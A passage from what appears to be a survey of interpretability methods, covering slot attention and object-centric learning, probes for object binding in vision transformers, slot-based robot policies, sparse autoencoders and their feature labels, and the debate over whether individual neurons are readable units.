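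The XOR results are harder to accommodate, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the level and the purpose the same. Each algorithm that fits is correct about control, since swapping the activations it names changes the answer as it predicts. But the swaps don't support the claim that the network computes XOR by one of these algorithms and not the other. That claim needs a test for which the two algorithms predict different results, like the test of hiding the enemy paddle in *Pong*.

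## Letting a learning method find the objects

In the methods described so far, a person wrote down the objects or variables in advance. *Object-centric learning* instead trains a model to divide a scene into objects without labels or outlines. A finding about "the ball" would no longer depend on a designer's list if the divisions came entirely from the images, but designers still make choices that affect what counts as one object. These choices are easy to overlook because they look like technical settings.

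### How slot attention divides an image

Most of these models use slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). An image network first turns the picture into a grid of vectors, each describing one patch and its position. The model has a fixed number of *slots*, vectors that it fills with descriptions of parts of the scene. The slots start as random draws from the same learned distribution, and the model then updates them three times.

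Each update begins with a matching score mᵢₖ between every patch i and every slot k. A softmax turns the scores for patch i into weights:

aᵢₖ = exp(mᵢₖ) / Σₗ exp(mᵢₗ)

Each patch's weights sum to 1 across the slots, so if one slot gets more of a patch, the others get less. Researchers therefore say that the slots compete. Entities don't compete in this way in the attention described earlier, so any number of them can take most of their information from the ball.

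Each slot then receives a weighted average of the patches' messages vᵢ:

uₖ = Σᵢ aᵢₖvᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢₖ

Finally, a small network combines uₖ with the slot's old value. All slots share this network, so none is reserved for a particular kind of object.

Suppose there are two slots and two patches, one showing the ball and one showing the agent's paddle. For simplicity, each message is a height, 120 for the ball and 105 for the paddle. If the ball's patch scores 3 with the first slot and 0 with the second, and the paddle's patch scores the reverse, each patch's weight is about 0.95 for its higher-scoring slot and 0.05 for the other. The first slot then receives an average of 119.3 and the second 105.7. In the next round, each slot is likely to match its own patch even better. Locatello and colleagues compare the procedure to k-means clustering, which assigns each point to the nearest center and then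 moves each center to the average of its points.

Nothing yet makes the slots useful. For that, a decoder turns each slot separately into a full-size picture and a mask, which marks where in the image that picture should appear. The masks add up to 1 at every pixel, and the model combines the pictures:

reconstruction = Σₖ maskₖ × pictureₖ

Training adjusts the whole model to make the reconstruction resemble the original image. Each slot can hold only limited information, so researchers hope it will describe one coherent thing.

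On computer-generated scenes of up to six simple shapes, a model with seven slots grouped the pixels by shape almost perfectly. It scored 98.8% on the adjusted Rand index, a measure of agreement with the true outlines on which random grouping scores about 0. When Locatello and colleagues replaced slot attention with an ordinary network that also filled seven vectors, the score fell to 60.4%. The match with the shapes is therefore a real result. The slots also account for the whole scene, but that is an artifact of the design, because the softmax assigns every patch to some slot whatever the model has learned.

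### How many objects there are depends on the number of slots

The designer picks the number of slots before training. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this choice matters, using scenes that needed at most 11 slots, ten for the objects and one for the background. The researchers tried 225 combinations of slot numbers in training and in later use, with three models for each.

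Models trained with far too many slots split objects into parts, such as the sides of a cube. Those trained with too few put several objects into one slot and also split others. Changing the number of slots after training did not fix these errors. A model trained with about the right number could use extra slots later with little effect, but it merged objects when given fewer. The researchers found much the same pattern in three kinds of model on five sets of images and videos.

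Picking the model that reconstructs the images best is a poor way to find the right number of slots, because a model can split a cube into its sides and still reconstruct the image just as well. Reconstruction quality had a correlation of only 0.45 with overall agreement with the true objects. Its correlation was 0.88 with a measure of whether pixels in the same slot belong to the same object, but a model can score well on that measure while splitting every object into several slots.

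The problem was smaller when models had to predict how the scene would look from another camera position instead of reproducing the image they received. These models kept most objects whole even with many surplus slots, and the decline became noticeable only at extremes such as 48 slots for scenes that needed five. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that splitting an object brings no benefit here because the camera never moves around one part without the rest.

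The reconstruction target matters even more in photographs. In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) found that slot attention trained to reproduce the pixels of real photographs did not find objects. When a pretrained network supplied the patch vectors, slot attention divided the pictures into stripes. Their model, DINOSAUR, reconstructs the activations of DINO, an image network trained on photographs without labels. With this target, the slots often matched people, animals and vehicles.

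DINOSAUR has no single best number of slots. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that often contain dozens of objects, 9 to 11 slots worked best for separating individual objects and 7 worked best for separating classes. Related objects tend to share a slot when there are few slots, and a single object gets split across several when there are many. An analyst who studied only a seven-slot model might conclude that it represents a crowd as one object, when a ten-slot model would have separated the people.

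The designer's choice of decoder also affects how the method groups objects, even when nobody has listed categories such as "people". One version of DINOSAUR decodes each slot separately, and another reconstructs the image from all the slots together. On COCO, switching from separate to joint decoding raised the average overlap with whole classes from 30.9 to 39.7 out of 100, but raised the overlap with individual objects only from 27.7 to 31.6. The version with separate decoding was better at telling similar objects apart. Seitzer and colleagues conclude that the joint decoder is biased toward putting related objects in the same slot.

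### Split and merged slots

Recent methods are designed to correct the number of slots automatically. Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Slots Compete* that two slots often cover overlapping regions of one object. Their method measures the overlap between every pair of slots, merges the pair that overlaps most, and repeats this until no overlap exceeds a threshold set from the overlaps seen during training.

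Adding merging to DINOSAUR during training raised the overlap with classes on one set of photographs from 51.2 to 55.3. Switching off the redundant slots instead left the score at 51.2, which suggests that those slots held information about the object that the others lacked. For one picture of a dog, a classifier given the original slot assigned a probability of 44% to "sheep" and 18% to "dog". With merging, the probability of "dog" rose to 67%.

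If an object is split across two slots, each would get part of the credit in the attributions discussed earlier, and the total can change, as it did for the paddle listed in pieces. Deleting a slot may also fail to remove the object. When Chatzisavvas and colleagues deleted one object's slot in a slot-based image generator, parts of the object stayed in the picture because other slots also represented it.

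Moon, Seong and Heo (2026), in *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum*, try to prevent models from splitting one object in a video across several slots. They argue that a model given all its slots at the start will use them all, since using more slots usually improves the reconstruction. Their model therefore starts with two slots and gets more at two later points in training, mainly as copies of slots whose regions it reconstructs badly. On real videos, this reduced the number of slots per detected object from 1.38 to 1.26. But the designer still chose the schedule, which for these videos goes from two slots to three to seven, and set the last number to match an earlier model.

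The two groups disagree about how to measure success. Moon and colleagues treat a rise in the adjusted Rand index, from 38.0 to 44.8 on the real videos, as direct evidence that their model splits fewer objects. Chatzisavvas and colleagues refuse to report this index because it favors models that merge objects. They consider such figures potentially misleading, even though their own method nearly doubled the index on one set of images, from 32.2 to 64.1.

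Moon and colleagues partly address this by also counting how many true objects each matched slot contained. That number fell slightly, from 1.21 to 1.18, so their model did not reduce splitting by merging more objects. On scenes with up to 23 mostly small objects, however, their method improved the index by less than a point. They attribute this to merging, which their method was not designed to fix.

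All these scores compare slots with outlines that people drew or a graphics program supplied. A model that assigned a car's wheels to a separate slot would lose points, even if wheels were a sensible unit for predicting how the car moves.

### When the images determine the objects

Zimmermann and colleagues say that without further guidance, dividing an image into objects is "in principle ill-defined". A tree could be one object, or its trunk, branches and leaves could be separate objects. A quantity is *identifiable* if enough data would determine it, and two theorems clarify when objects are identifiable.

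The first is a negative result about *disentangled* representations, in which each internal number tracks one independent factor, such as an object's height or color. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, by Francesco Locatello and colleagues (2019), proved that no method can identify such factors from data without assumptions about the data or the model.

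The proof is short. Suppose a program draws pictures from two independent numbers, z₁ and z₂, which both follow the same bell curve centered on zero. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

The new numbers, u₁ and u₂, are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A second program could receive them, convert them back to z₁ and z₂, and draw the same pictures with the same frequencies. Nobody could tell from any number of pictures which program drew them, yet each of the second program's numbers mixes both of the original factors. If the factors follow some other smooth distribution, one can stretch each into a bell curve, apply the same mixing, and reverse the stretching.

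The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models and found that random starting points and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The search for objects can still succeed despite the theorem, because slot attention builds in assumptions. But the theorem implies that when a model finds the intended objects, those assumptions are partly responsible.

*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves that object-centric representations can be learned under two main conditions. Each pixel must depend on at most one object, and no object's pixels can divide into two groups that vary independently. The second condition is called *irreducibility*.

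Pong illustrates irreducibility. One number, its vertical position, describes the paddle's upper half, and another describes its lower half. But the halves always move together, so one number is enough for the whole paddle. Describing the halves separately takes two numbers, more than the whole requires, so the paddle is a single object. The ball needs two numbers, for its horizontal and vertical positions. Describing the ball and the paddle together takes three numbers, as many as describing them separately, so they are two objects.

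If both conditions hold, the model reconstructs the images perfectly, and its decoder also lets each pixel depend on only one slot, then each slot must contain all the information about one object and none about any other. The slots can come in any order, and each can encode its object in its own way.

These assumptions are demanding. A shadow that one object casts on another breaks the first condition. Slot attention's usual decoder doesn't strictly satisfy the rule about pixels, because every slot affects the masks. The theorem also assumes that the slots match the true objects in number and size and that every combination of object states can occur. In ordinary Pong, the ball and the enemy paddle are hardly ever at very different heights, so even this theorem gives little assurance that a model would represent them separately.

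The definition of irreducibility also determines whether a tree is one object or many. Leaves that flutter separately in the wind are separate objects, while a rigid toy tree is a single object. This definition is sensible for predicting motion, and it fits the finding that models trained on several camera positions rarely split objects, but someone who wants to count trees will need another one. The theorem shows that a model can recover objects that meet a precise definition, but people still have to decide whether that definition suits their purpose.

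### Networks that nobody trained to find objects

Slots force a model to divide the scene, so finding a division in a slot model is weak evidence that ordinary networks divide scenes too. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) looked for objects in networks without slots. *Binding* is a term from psychology for grouping separate features into one object.

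The researchers took the activation vectors of pairs of patches in vision transformers and trained probes to predict whether both patches belonged to the same object. Their main probe multiplies the two vectors, x and y:

probability of same object = σ(xᵀMy + b)

Training chooses the weights in M and the constant b, and σ turns the result into a probability.

A linear probe can't, in general, tell whether two patches belong to the same object. It gives each patch a score and adds the two scores. If patches from object A score s and patches from object B score t, two A patches total 2s, two B patches total 2t, and a mixed pair totals s + t. The mixed total is always halfway between the other two, so no threshold can accept both matching pairs and reject the mixed one. Multiplying the patches' codes solves the problem. If A has the code +1 and B has −1, the product is +1 for matching pairs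 and −1 for mixed ones.

The researchers used human outlines of objects in ADE20K, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The best results for several large networks were:

| Network | How it was trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | To give matching outputs for altered views of an image | 90.2% |
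| ViT-L | To name the main object | 84.2% |
| CLIP | To match images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | To fill in missing patches | 76.3% |
| Always "different" | | 72.6% |

The result for DINOv2 covers about 64% of the distance between always answering "different" and a perfect score. The researchers used the same kind of probe on MAE, which has a similar architecture, and got a weak result, so the method doesn't produce a high score for every network.

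One test image contained two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat. The probe separated the individual cars increasingly well up to the middle layers of DINOv2, but in later layers it grouped all the red cars together. An analyst who checked only the last layers could easily conclude that the network never distinguished the cars.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the signal matters. They used the probe to extract the part of each patch's activations that encodes which object it belongs to, and shuffled these parts among the patches. After they retrained the final stage, which outlines objects, the overlap between its outlines and individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. The error on DINOv2's original training task rose from 0.618 to 0.675. Replacing each patch's signal with the average for its true object raised the overlap from 35.1% to 37.0%.

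Shuffling replaces the signal with a wrong one, though people often describe this experiment as removing the signal. Shuffling any large part of the activations might do some harm, so a stronger test would compare the drop with the effect of shuffling a random part of the same size. The improvement from the true averages is harder to dismiss, though it used information from human outlines that the network never received. The researchers say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks. They also found that patches in the middle layers attend somewhat more to patches of the same object. The correlations were about 0.16 and 0.20, so the signal accounts for at most a few percent of the variation in attention.

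### How far the same-object signal reaches

A probe might reach 90% accuracy simply by linking neighboring patches, without detecting whole objects, because two patches of one object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, tested how the signal changes with distance.

Singal trained probes on equal numbers of same-object and different-object patch pairs from DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3, then grouped the same-object pairs by object size and the distance between patches. If the network labeled whole objects, the distance should not matter. But for the largest objects, the average probability that DINOv3's probe gave to "same object" fell from 0.74 for patches less than 3 apart to 0.50 for those more than 22 apart.

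A curve with two parts fits the decline well:

P(same | d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c

Here d is the distance in patches. The first part fades with distance, and c is the floor that remains however far apart the patches are. On COCO, λ was about 5.5 patches, so the fading part halved roughly every 4 patches. The floor was 0.43, so for distant patches of the same object, the probe's output slightly favored "different".

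The decline appeared with three types of probe, but its size varied. In DINOv3, the drop from near to far pairs was 0.19 with one type of probe and 0.44 with another, so the exact range depends partly on the probe. CLIP showed the same pattern as the DINO networks. MAE scored 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5, so it had almost no signal that could decline.

The probe also had trouble separating objects of the same class. For example, it correctly rejected pairs of patches from two different chairs 12 to 13 percentage points less often than pairs from a chair and a table. The gap remained when Singal compared pairs at similar distances and objects of similar size. A simple measure of similarity between the patches' activations showed a gap only about half as large. The signal therefore seems to combine whether two patches are near each other with whether they show the same kind of thing, and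 neither is quite the same as whether they belong to one object.

Singal also reports that the probe groups parts with their wholes, linking a mug's handle to the mug as readily as it links two patches of the mug. This result is weaker evidence about the network, because the probe learned from outlines of whole objects, which presumably include the handle. A probe trained on outlines of parts might separate handles from mugs using the same activations.

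Both studies trained their probes on outlines drawn by people, although the networks had learned without object labels. The results therefore show that some networks encode information from which a probe can partly recover those outlines, but not that the networks themselves divide the scene at those boundaries. Singal does not claim to have found the mechanism, and suggests disturbing the network's information about position as the next test.

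### Objects in robot control

Slots can also serve as the input to a policy. Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, trained policies for robot arms to imitate demonstrations. They kept each image network frozen, so training changed only the policy. One policy received a grid of DINOv2 activations, and others received slots computed from DINOv2. These were their success rates on simulated tabletop tasks after changes to the scene:

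| Input to the policy | Extra objects | New textures | New lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of activations | 39% | 27% | 52% |
| Slots trained on COCO | 21% | 48% | 71% |
| Slots trained on robot videos | 46% | 36% | 65% |

Slots helped with new textures and lighting, but with extra objects on the table, the slots trained on COCO did worse than the grid. The attention maps suggest that this happened because features of the new objects ended up in the same slots as the gripper or the target, so the policy received a mixture.

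More slots helped to keep the extra objects apart but lowered success in the original scenes. Chapin and colleagues took the slot model trained on robot videos with 10 slots, varied the number of slots, and trained a new policy for each setting. With extra objects on the table, the success rate was 34% with 4 slots and 60% with 20. In the original scenes, it fell from 76% with 10 slots to about 61% with more. They think the surplus slots split the relevant objects and gave the policy more vectors to sort through. The best number of slots therefore depended on how cluttered the table would be, which the designer has to guess in advance.

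*More Structure, Not More Capacity* (Li, Chapin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled comparison. A simulated arm has to pick up a red cube and place it at a target, with both in positions it did not see in training. The researchers kept the policy's design the same and changed only the frozen image network that supplied its input. The arm succeeded 55.0% of the time with seven slots for each camera, 32.6% with a single vector summarizing each image, and 31.7% with a coarse grid of 16 patches. The grid supplied more vectors than the slots did, so the number of vectors doesn't explain the slots' advantage.

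Each of these policies also received the target's position in both camera images, which the researchers calculated from the simulator's coordinates. Without it, the slot policy succeeded only 31.0% of the time. Supplying this one variable by hand therefore raised the success rate about as much as switching from a summary vector to slots. The pretrained slot model came with seven slots, and nobody adjusted that number for the task. The model had also received extra training on COCO, so it differed from the summary vector in more than its structure.

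Even a perfect comparison would show only that slots make a useful input. The experiment doesn't support the further claim that any policy that picks up cubes well must represent objects. The slot model separated the cube from the table before the policy received any input, much as a hand-written list does. The policy that received the summary vector still succeeded about a third of the time, and its success rate doesn't show which variables it used. Its lower score could mean that the summary lacked the cube's exact position, or that the position was there in a form that was hard for the policy to extract.

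A policy trained directly on pixels might do the task with no variable for the cube. It could, for example, track the gap between the gripper and the nearest red edge, and close the gripper when the gap disappears. It would do the same for a red ball or a painted red line, so a designer could discover the rule by putting a red line on the table. The slot policy needs testing too, because a slot that covers the cube may also contain part of the gripper, and the policy may respond to either. Showing that a policy uses the cube's position would require editing that particular policy's activations, as in the test described earlier for the ball's height in Pong.

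## Features found without a list of concepts

An analyst could also start without a list of concepts such as "cube" and "gripper". To learn whether a policy trained on pixels has a variable for the cube, the analyst would have an algorithm split the policy's activations into parts, then work out what each part stands for. People still have to choose the algorithm and its settings and name the parts.

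### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual algorithm is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. Researchers use it mainly on language models, where a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) argued for this approach on the grounds that the neuron, though the most natural unit of computation, is not a natural unit for human understanding.

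Let x be the vector of activations in one layer. The autoencoder turns x into a code f, a list of numbers that are never negative, and then rebuilds x from the code:

f = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Df + d

Here σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the matrices E and D and the constants e and d. Each number in the code has its own direction in activation space, which is a column of D. To rebuild x, the autoencoder multiplies each direction by its number and adds up the results. The set of directions is the *dictionary*, and each entry is a proposed *learned feature*, which is active when its number is above zero. In the most common version, training minimizes

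loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the code to zero, and λ sets its strength.

The designer chooses the number of entries, the strength of the penalty, the layer and the data, and these choices all affect which features are found, even though none of them specifies an object. Suppose a network encodes "blue" and "square" as perpendicular vectors of length 1, and its activations for a blue square are the sum of the two. If every dictionary entry also has length 1, a dictionary with one entry for each property uses both with a value of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A dictionary with a single entry for "blue square" uses it with a value of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the loss is lower for the combined entry even though the network encodes the two properties separately.

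The choice of data could cause the same problem in Pong. A network might encode the height of the ball along one direction and the height of the enemy paddle along another. On ordinary frames the two heights are nearly equal, so a single entry pointing halfway between the directions would rebuild both almost perfectly, at a lower penalty than two separate entries. An analyst would then find a single feature, even though the network encodes two variables.

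### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested how much the number of dictionary entries matters. They call a list of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Some researchers had hoped to find such a list by making the dictionary large enough.

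They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. To compare two dictionaries, they used a method they call stitching. For each entry in the larger dictionary, they found the entry in the smaller one with the most similar direction, then measured how the reconstruction changed when they added the larger dictionary's entry to the smaller dictionary.

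Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 entries of the smallest. Adding all 657 to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%, so they carried information that it lacked. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary's error was 2.70 on text where this entry was inactive and 3.29 where it was active, while the larger dictionary's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Most of the other 879 entries made the reconstruction worse when added, because they added information that the smaller dictionary had already included.

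A larger dictionary is therefore more complete, but Leask and colleagues found that its entries can often be broken into smaller parts. They trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 entries, on the 49,152 directions of one large dictionary. It rebuilt each direction from about four of its own entries on average. The feature for Albert Einstein broke into parts for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The feature for rugby included a part for words that start with R and one for Ireland.

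To check the parts, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also closely resembled entries in ordinary dictionaries of a similar size, which suggests that large dictionaries often combine what small ones keep separate.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, and they don't know whether such canonical units exist at all. They advise researchers to try several sizes and use the one that suits the task. In one of their tests, they used a single feature to predict a property of a text, such as its language, and the best size varied by dataset.

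The evidence for missing information is stronger than the evidence for divisible features. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. Someone chose its size too, so there is no more reason to treat its parts as final than those of the first. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that it was tested only on rebuilding directions, not on activations or interventions. A network might place its Einstein direction near those for scientists and Germany because the subjects are related, and still use it as a single variable.

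The features are far from random, however. When Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 entries from different random starting points, 94% of the entries in one had a close match in the other. The matching features could still be artifacts, because two runs with the same objective can share its biases. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with two clusters, in which a randomly built dictionary of 1,000 entries had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. A designer who sets the dictionary size to 1,000 can therefore get a finely divided list from data that contains only two clusters.

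The penalty can also make a feature miss cases it should cover. In another example from the survey, Chanin and colleagues found an entry in a dictionary for the language model Gemma 2 2B that responds to words beginning with S but not to "short". A separate entry for "short" also carries the first-letter information, so the two don't both have to be active. When the researchers removed the "short" entry, the model's preference for S over other letters dropped sharply, while removing any other entry had little effect. A feature for the ball in Pong could likewise fail to respond in some frames because another entry carries the ball's position. An analyst who erased the feature and saw no change in those frames might wrongly conclude that the policy didn't use the ball's position.

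### Human words for learned features

A dictionary lists directions, but people want to know which concepts those directions represent, such as coffee or Einstein. Because a dictionary can have tens of thousands of entries, researchers usually have a language model name them. The model receives passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description. A model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and researchers score the feature by how well the predictions match its actual activity. The designer's concepts thus return at the end of the process, through the vocabulary of whoever writes the description.

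*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined such descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B, using public dictionaries with about 32,000 entries for each of the model's 32 layers. Some descriptions fit well. A feature in layer 18, described as "mentions of coffee and related terms", responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. The model normally continued "My favorite drink is" by writing about margaritas, but it wrote about coffee when the researchers strengthened the feature.

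A feature in layer 29 was described as "references to coffee", but it responded to the letters "coff", so it was also active on "coffin". The researchers confirmed this by suppressing the feature. Given a sentence about a funeral at which "five people lowered the", the model normally continued with "coffin", but with the feature suppressed it wrote "casket". The model could still refer to the object, so the feature controlled a string of letters rather than the concept.

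Other descriptions were wrong in different ways. One feature was described as "References to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", but it did not respond to the word "coffee" by itself and did respond to "cup of poison". Another feature, described as mentions of climate change, was active on over 96% of all tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes.

Five features in layer 18 have descriptions about coffee, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each one. The matching feature responded most strongly in only two of the five sets, compared with one expected by chance. They picked their examples by hand and could not estimate how common such errors are.

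In the "coff" case, the direction had a consistent effect and only its name was wrong. Starting from a hand-written list would have been worse, because nobody looking for concepts would have listed "coff", and the activations alone were enough to show that the name was wrong.

Automatic scores often fail to show whether a dictionary found anything in particular. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries whose directions hardly moved from their random starting values scored 0.87 on this kind of labeling test, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Human judgments have the same weakness. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, annotators found a common pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in 80% of cases, compared with 82% for random directions and 14% for random sets of sentences. Related sentences lie close together in activation space, so almost any direction picks out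 a group that someone can describe. A readable description is therefore largely an artifact of this clustering, and experiments such as the coffin test are needed to show what the feature does.

### The case for the network's own neurons

Late in 2026, several researchers argued that the search for better units than neurons had been largely unnecessary. If neurons are readable, an analyst doesn't need a dictionary and so doesn't have to choose its size or sparsity penalty.

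*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. Because a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

On this account, many neurons seem to detect a mixture of things because what they detect grew during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image network that supplied the best-known examples of unreadable neurons, with changes that help deep layers learn. Almost no neuron in the original's last layer was easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version,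 which had the same size and training data.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and someone has to decide whether those belong to the same job. Cammarata thinks the exact percentage matters little and is more interested in why things share a neuron.

How specific the neurons are also depends on the size of the network. In a small version of InceptionV1, one neuron covers many kinds of car, while larger versions have separate neurons for particular cars. Dictionary size has a similar effect, but an analyst can change the size of a dictionary without changing the network, whereas the number of neurons is a property of the network itself. If a small network has only one neuron for cars, we therefore learn something about how that network categorizes its inputs.

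*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines what neurons add to the information that later layers receive, not only what makes them fire. Each neuron adds one fixed vector multiplied by its activation. The paper uses the J-lens, which has a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary, based on how changes in the activations affect the chance of producing that word.

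One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". The automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled.

The J-lens's vocabulary is the set of words the model can produce. Its readings can be noisy, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards text positions that give poor readings. A similar tool for Pong would probably be less informative. A Pong policy outputs paddle moves, so the tool would show a neuron as favoring "up" or "down" whether the neuron followed the ball or the enemy paddle.

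Experiments support the view that neurons are useful as well as readable units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behavior on a test of subject-verb agreement. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, steered models about as well as trained methods do by using the vectors that single neurons add.

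*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studied a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the rest, though some had mixed roles.

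A language model given a written description of a neuron could also tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test would miss many errors like the coffin one. The description "references to coffee" would easily pass for a neuron that detects "coff", because random passages seldom mention coffins. A harder test used the descriptions to predict a neuron's activation at each token, then replaced the real values with the predictions. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

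inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons a model needs for each token fell with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron is readable, an account of one prediction could then run to hundreds of thousands of items, and someone would have to choose which to report.

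The reply also suggests that neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look selective partly because the model has already sorted the tokens. In two models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens instead. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, or tested the 90% estimate.

### Looking for objects in policies

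Researchers have applied similar methods to networks that play games or control robots. To check whether any features correspond to objects, they need a list of objects to compare the features with.

*Matrix factorization* is an older relative of the sparse autoencoder. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) applied it to a chess program that learned by playing against itself. Each layer of the network has 256 activations for every square of the board. The method approximates each square's activations as a weighted sum of K patterns shared by all squares, so the weights for each pattern form a picture of the board. The researchers chose K, and point out that the shape of the network favors a match between activations and squares, as it does in the Sokoban networks.

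*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) describes features by the squares where they are most active. Sorting the features by hand took too much labor, so the researchers grouped them with a clustering program. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) names features with short statements such as "the gripper is closing on the black bowl". This statement describes an event involving two objects, and a dictionary could have a feature for the event without having one for the bowl.

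*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares features directly with a human list. The agent plays a game in which it moves pieces into buckets and has to discover a hidden rule. For feature j and a concept c, such as "the agent selected a square", the precision is

Prec(j, c) = P(c is true | feature j is active)

If a feature is active in 50 decisions and the agent selects a square in 45 of them, the feature's precision for squares is 0.9. This could be good evidence that the feature tracks shape if the agent selects squares much less often overall, but if it selects them 90% of the time, a feature unrelated to shape will score about the same. A feature that tracks something missing from the list may have low precision for every listed concept, which makes it look like noise.

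Measures that use no list may not show whether the objects are there. Shi and colleagues cite tests by Karvonen and colleagues on networks trained on board games. Larger dictionaries recovered known facts about the board better, but the standard measures that don't refer to the board did not distinguish between the dictionaries.

In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained agents to play Pong while their early image layers kept their random starting weights. The next layer had 64 neurons. When the game was fully predictable, some of these agents used only one to three of them, while agents trained in the ordinary way used 55 to 64. Removing the active neurons reduced play to the level of random moves. This result limits what the features can be but does not identify them.

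In an agent with one active neuron, everything the policy gets from the screen passes through a single number, so the ball and the paddle can't each have their own neuron. The number might be the vertical distance between them, or, since the game repeats exactly, it might track the agent's place in a memorized routine.

With some randomness added to the game, three runs with the same settings produced agents that used 5, 7 and 11 neurons and scored 14, 18.4 and 18.7. So neither the game nor the list of objects in it determines the number of neurons.

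## Concepts the network has and the designer's list lacks

The usual list for *Pong* has three moving objects, but some of Norton's agents played with a single active neuron. A list can fail to match a network's variables in four main ways. The network may have a concept that the list lacks, split a listed concept into several, merge concepts that the list keeps apart, or draw a concept's boundary differently.

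### Split, merged and shifted concepts

In studies of *Sokoban* networks, Bush and colleagues used one label for the next push of a box off a square, but the network that Taufeeque and colleagues examined had separate channels for near and distant pushes.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) give a weaker example in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They used a program to search for concepts in a network that classifies film reviews, and it found two concepts for negative sentiment. One covered direct attacks with words such as "worst" and "awful", and the other covered milder complaints with words such as "not" and "too". But they had set the program to find four concepts, so the split may only reflect that number.

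*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible case of a network merging concepts that people keep separate. The researchers taught the language model Gemma a made-up word that means "single-sentence", then asked it for synonyms, one of which was "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 to 4. The researchers conclude that "lack" is a synonym for brevity among machines but not among people. The evidence is only behavioral, and a person given such an odd request might also guess that it meant a short answer.

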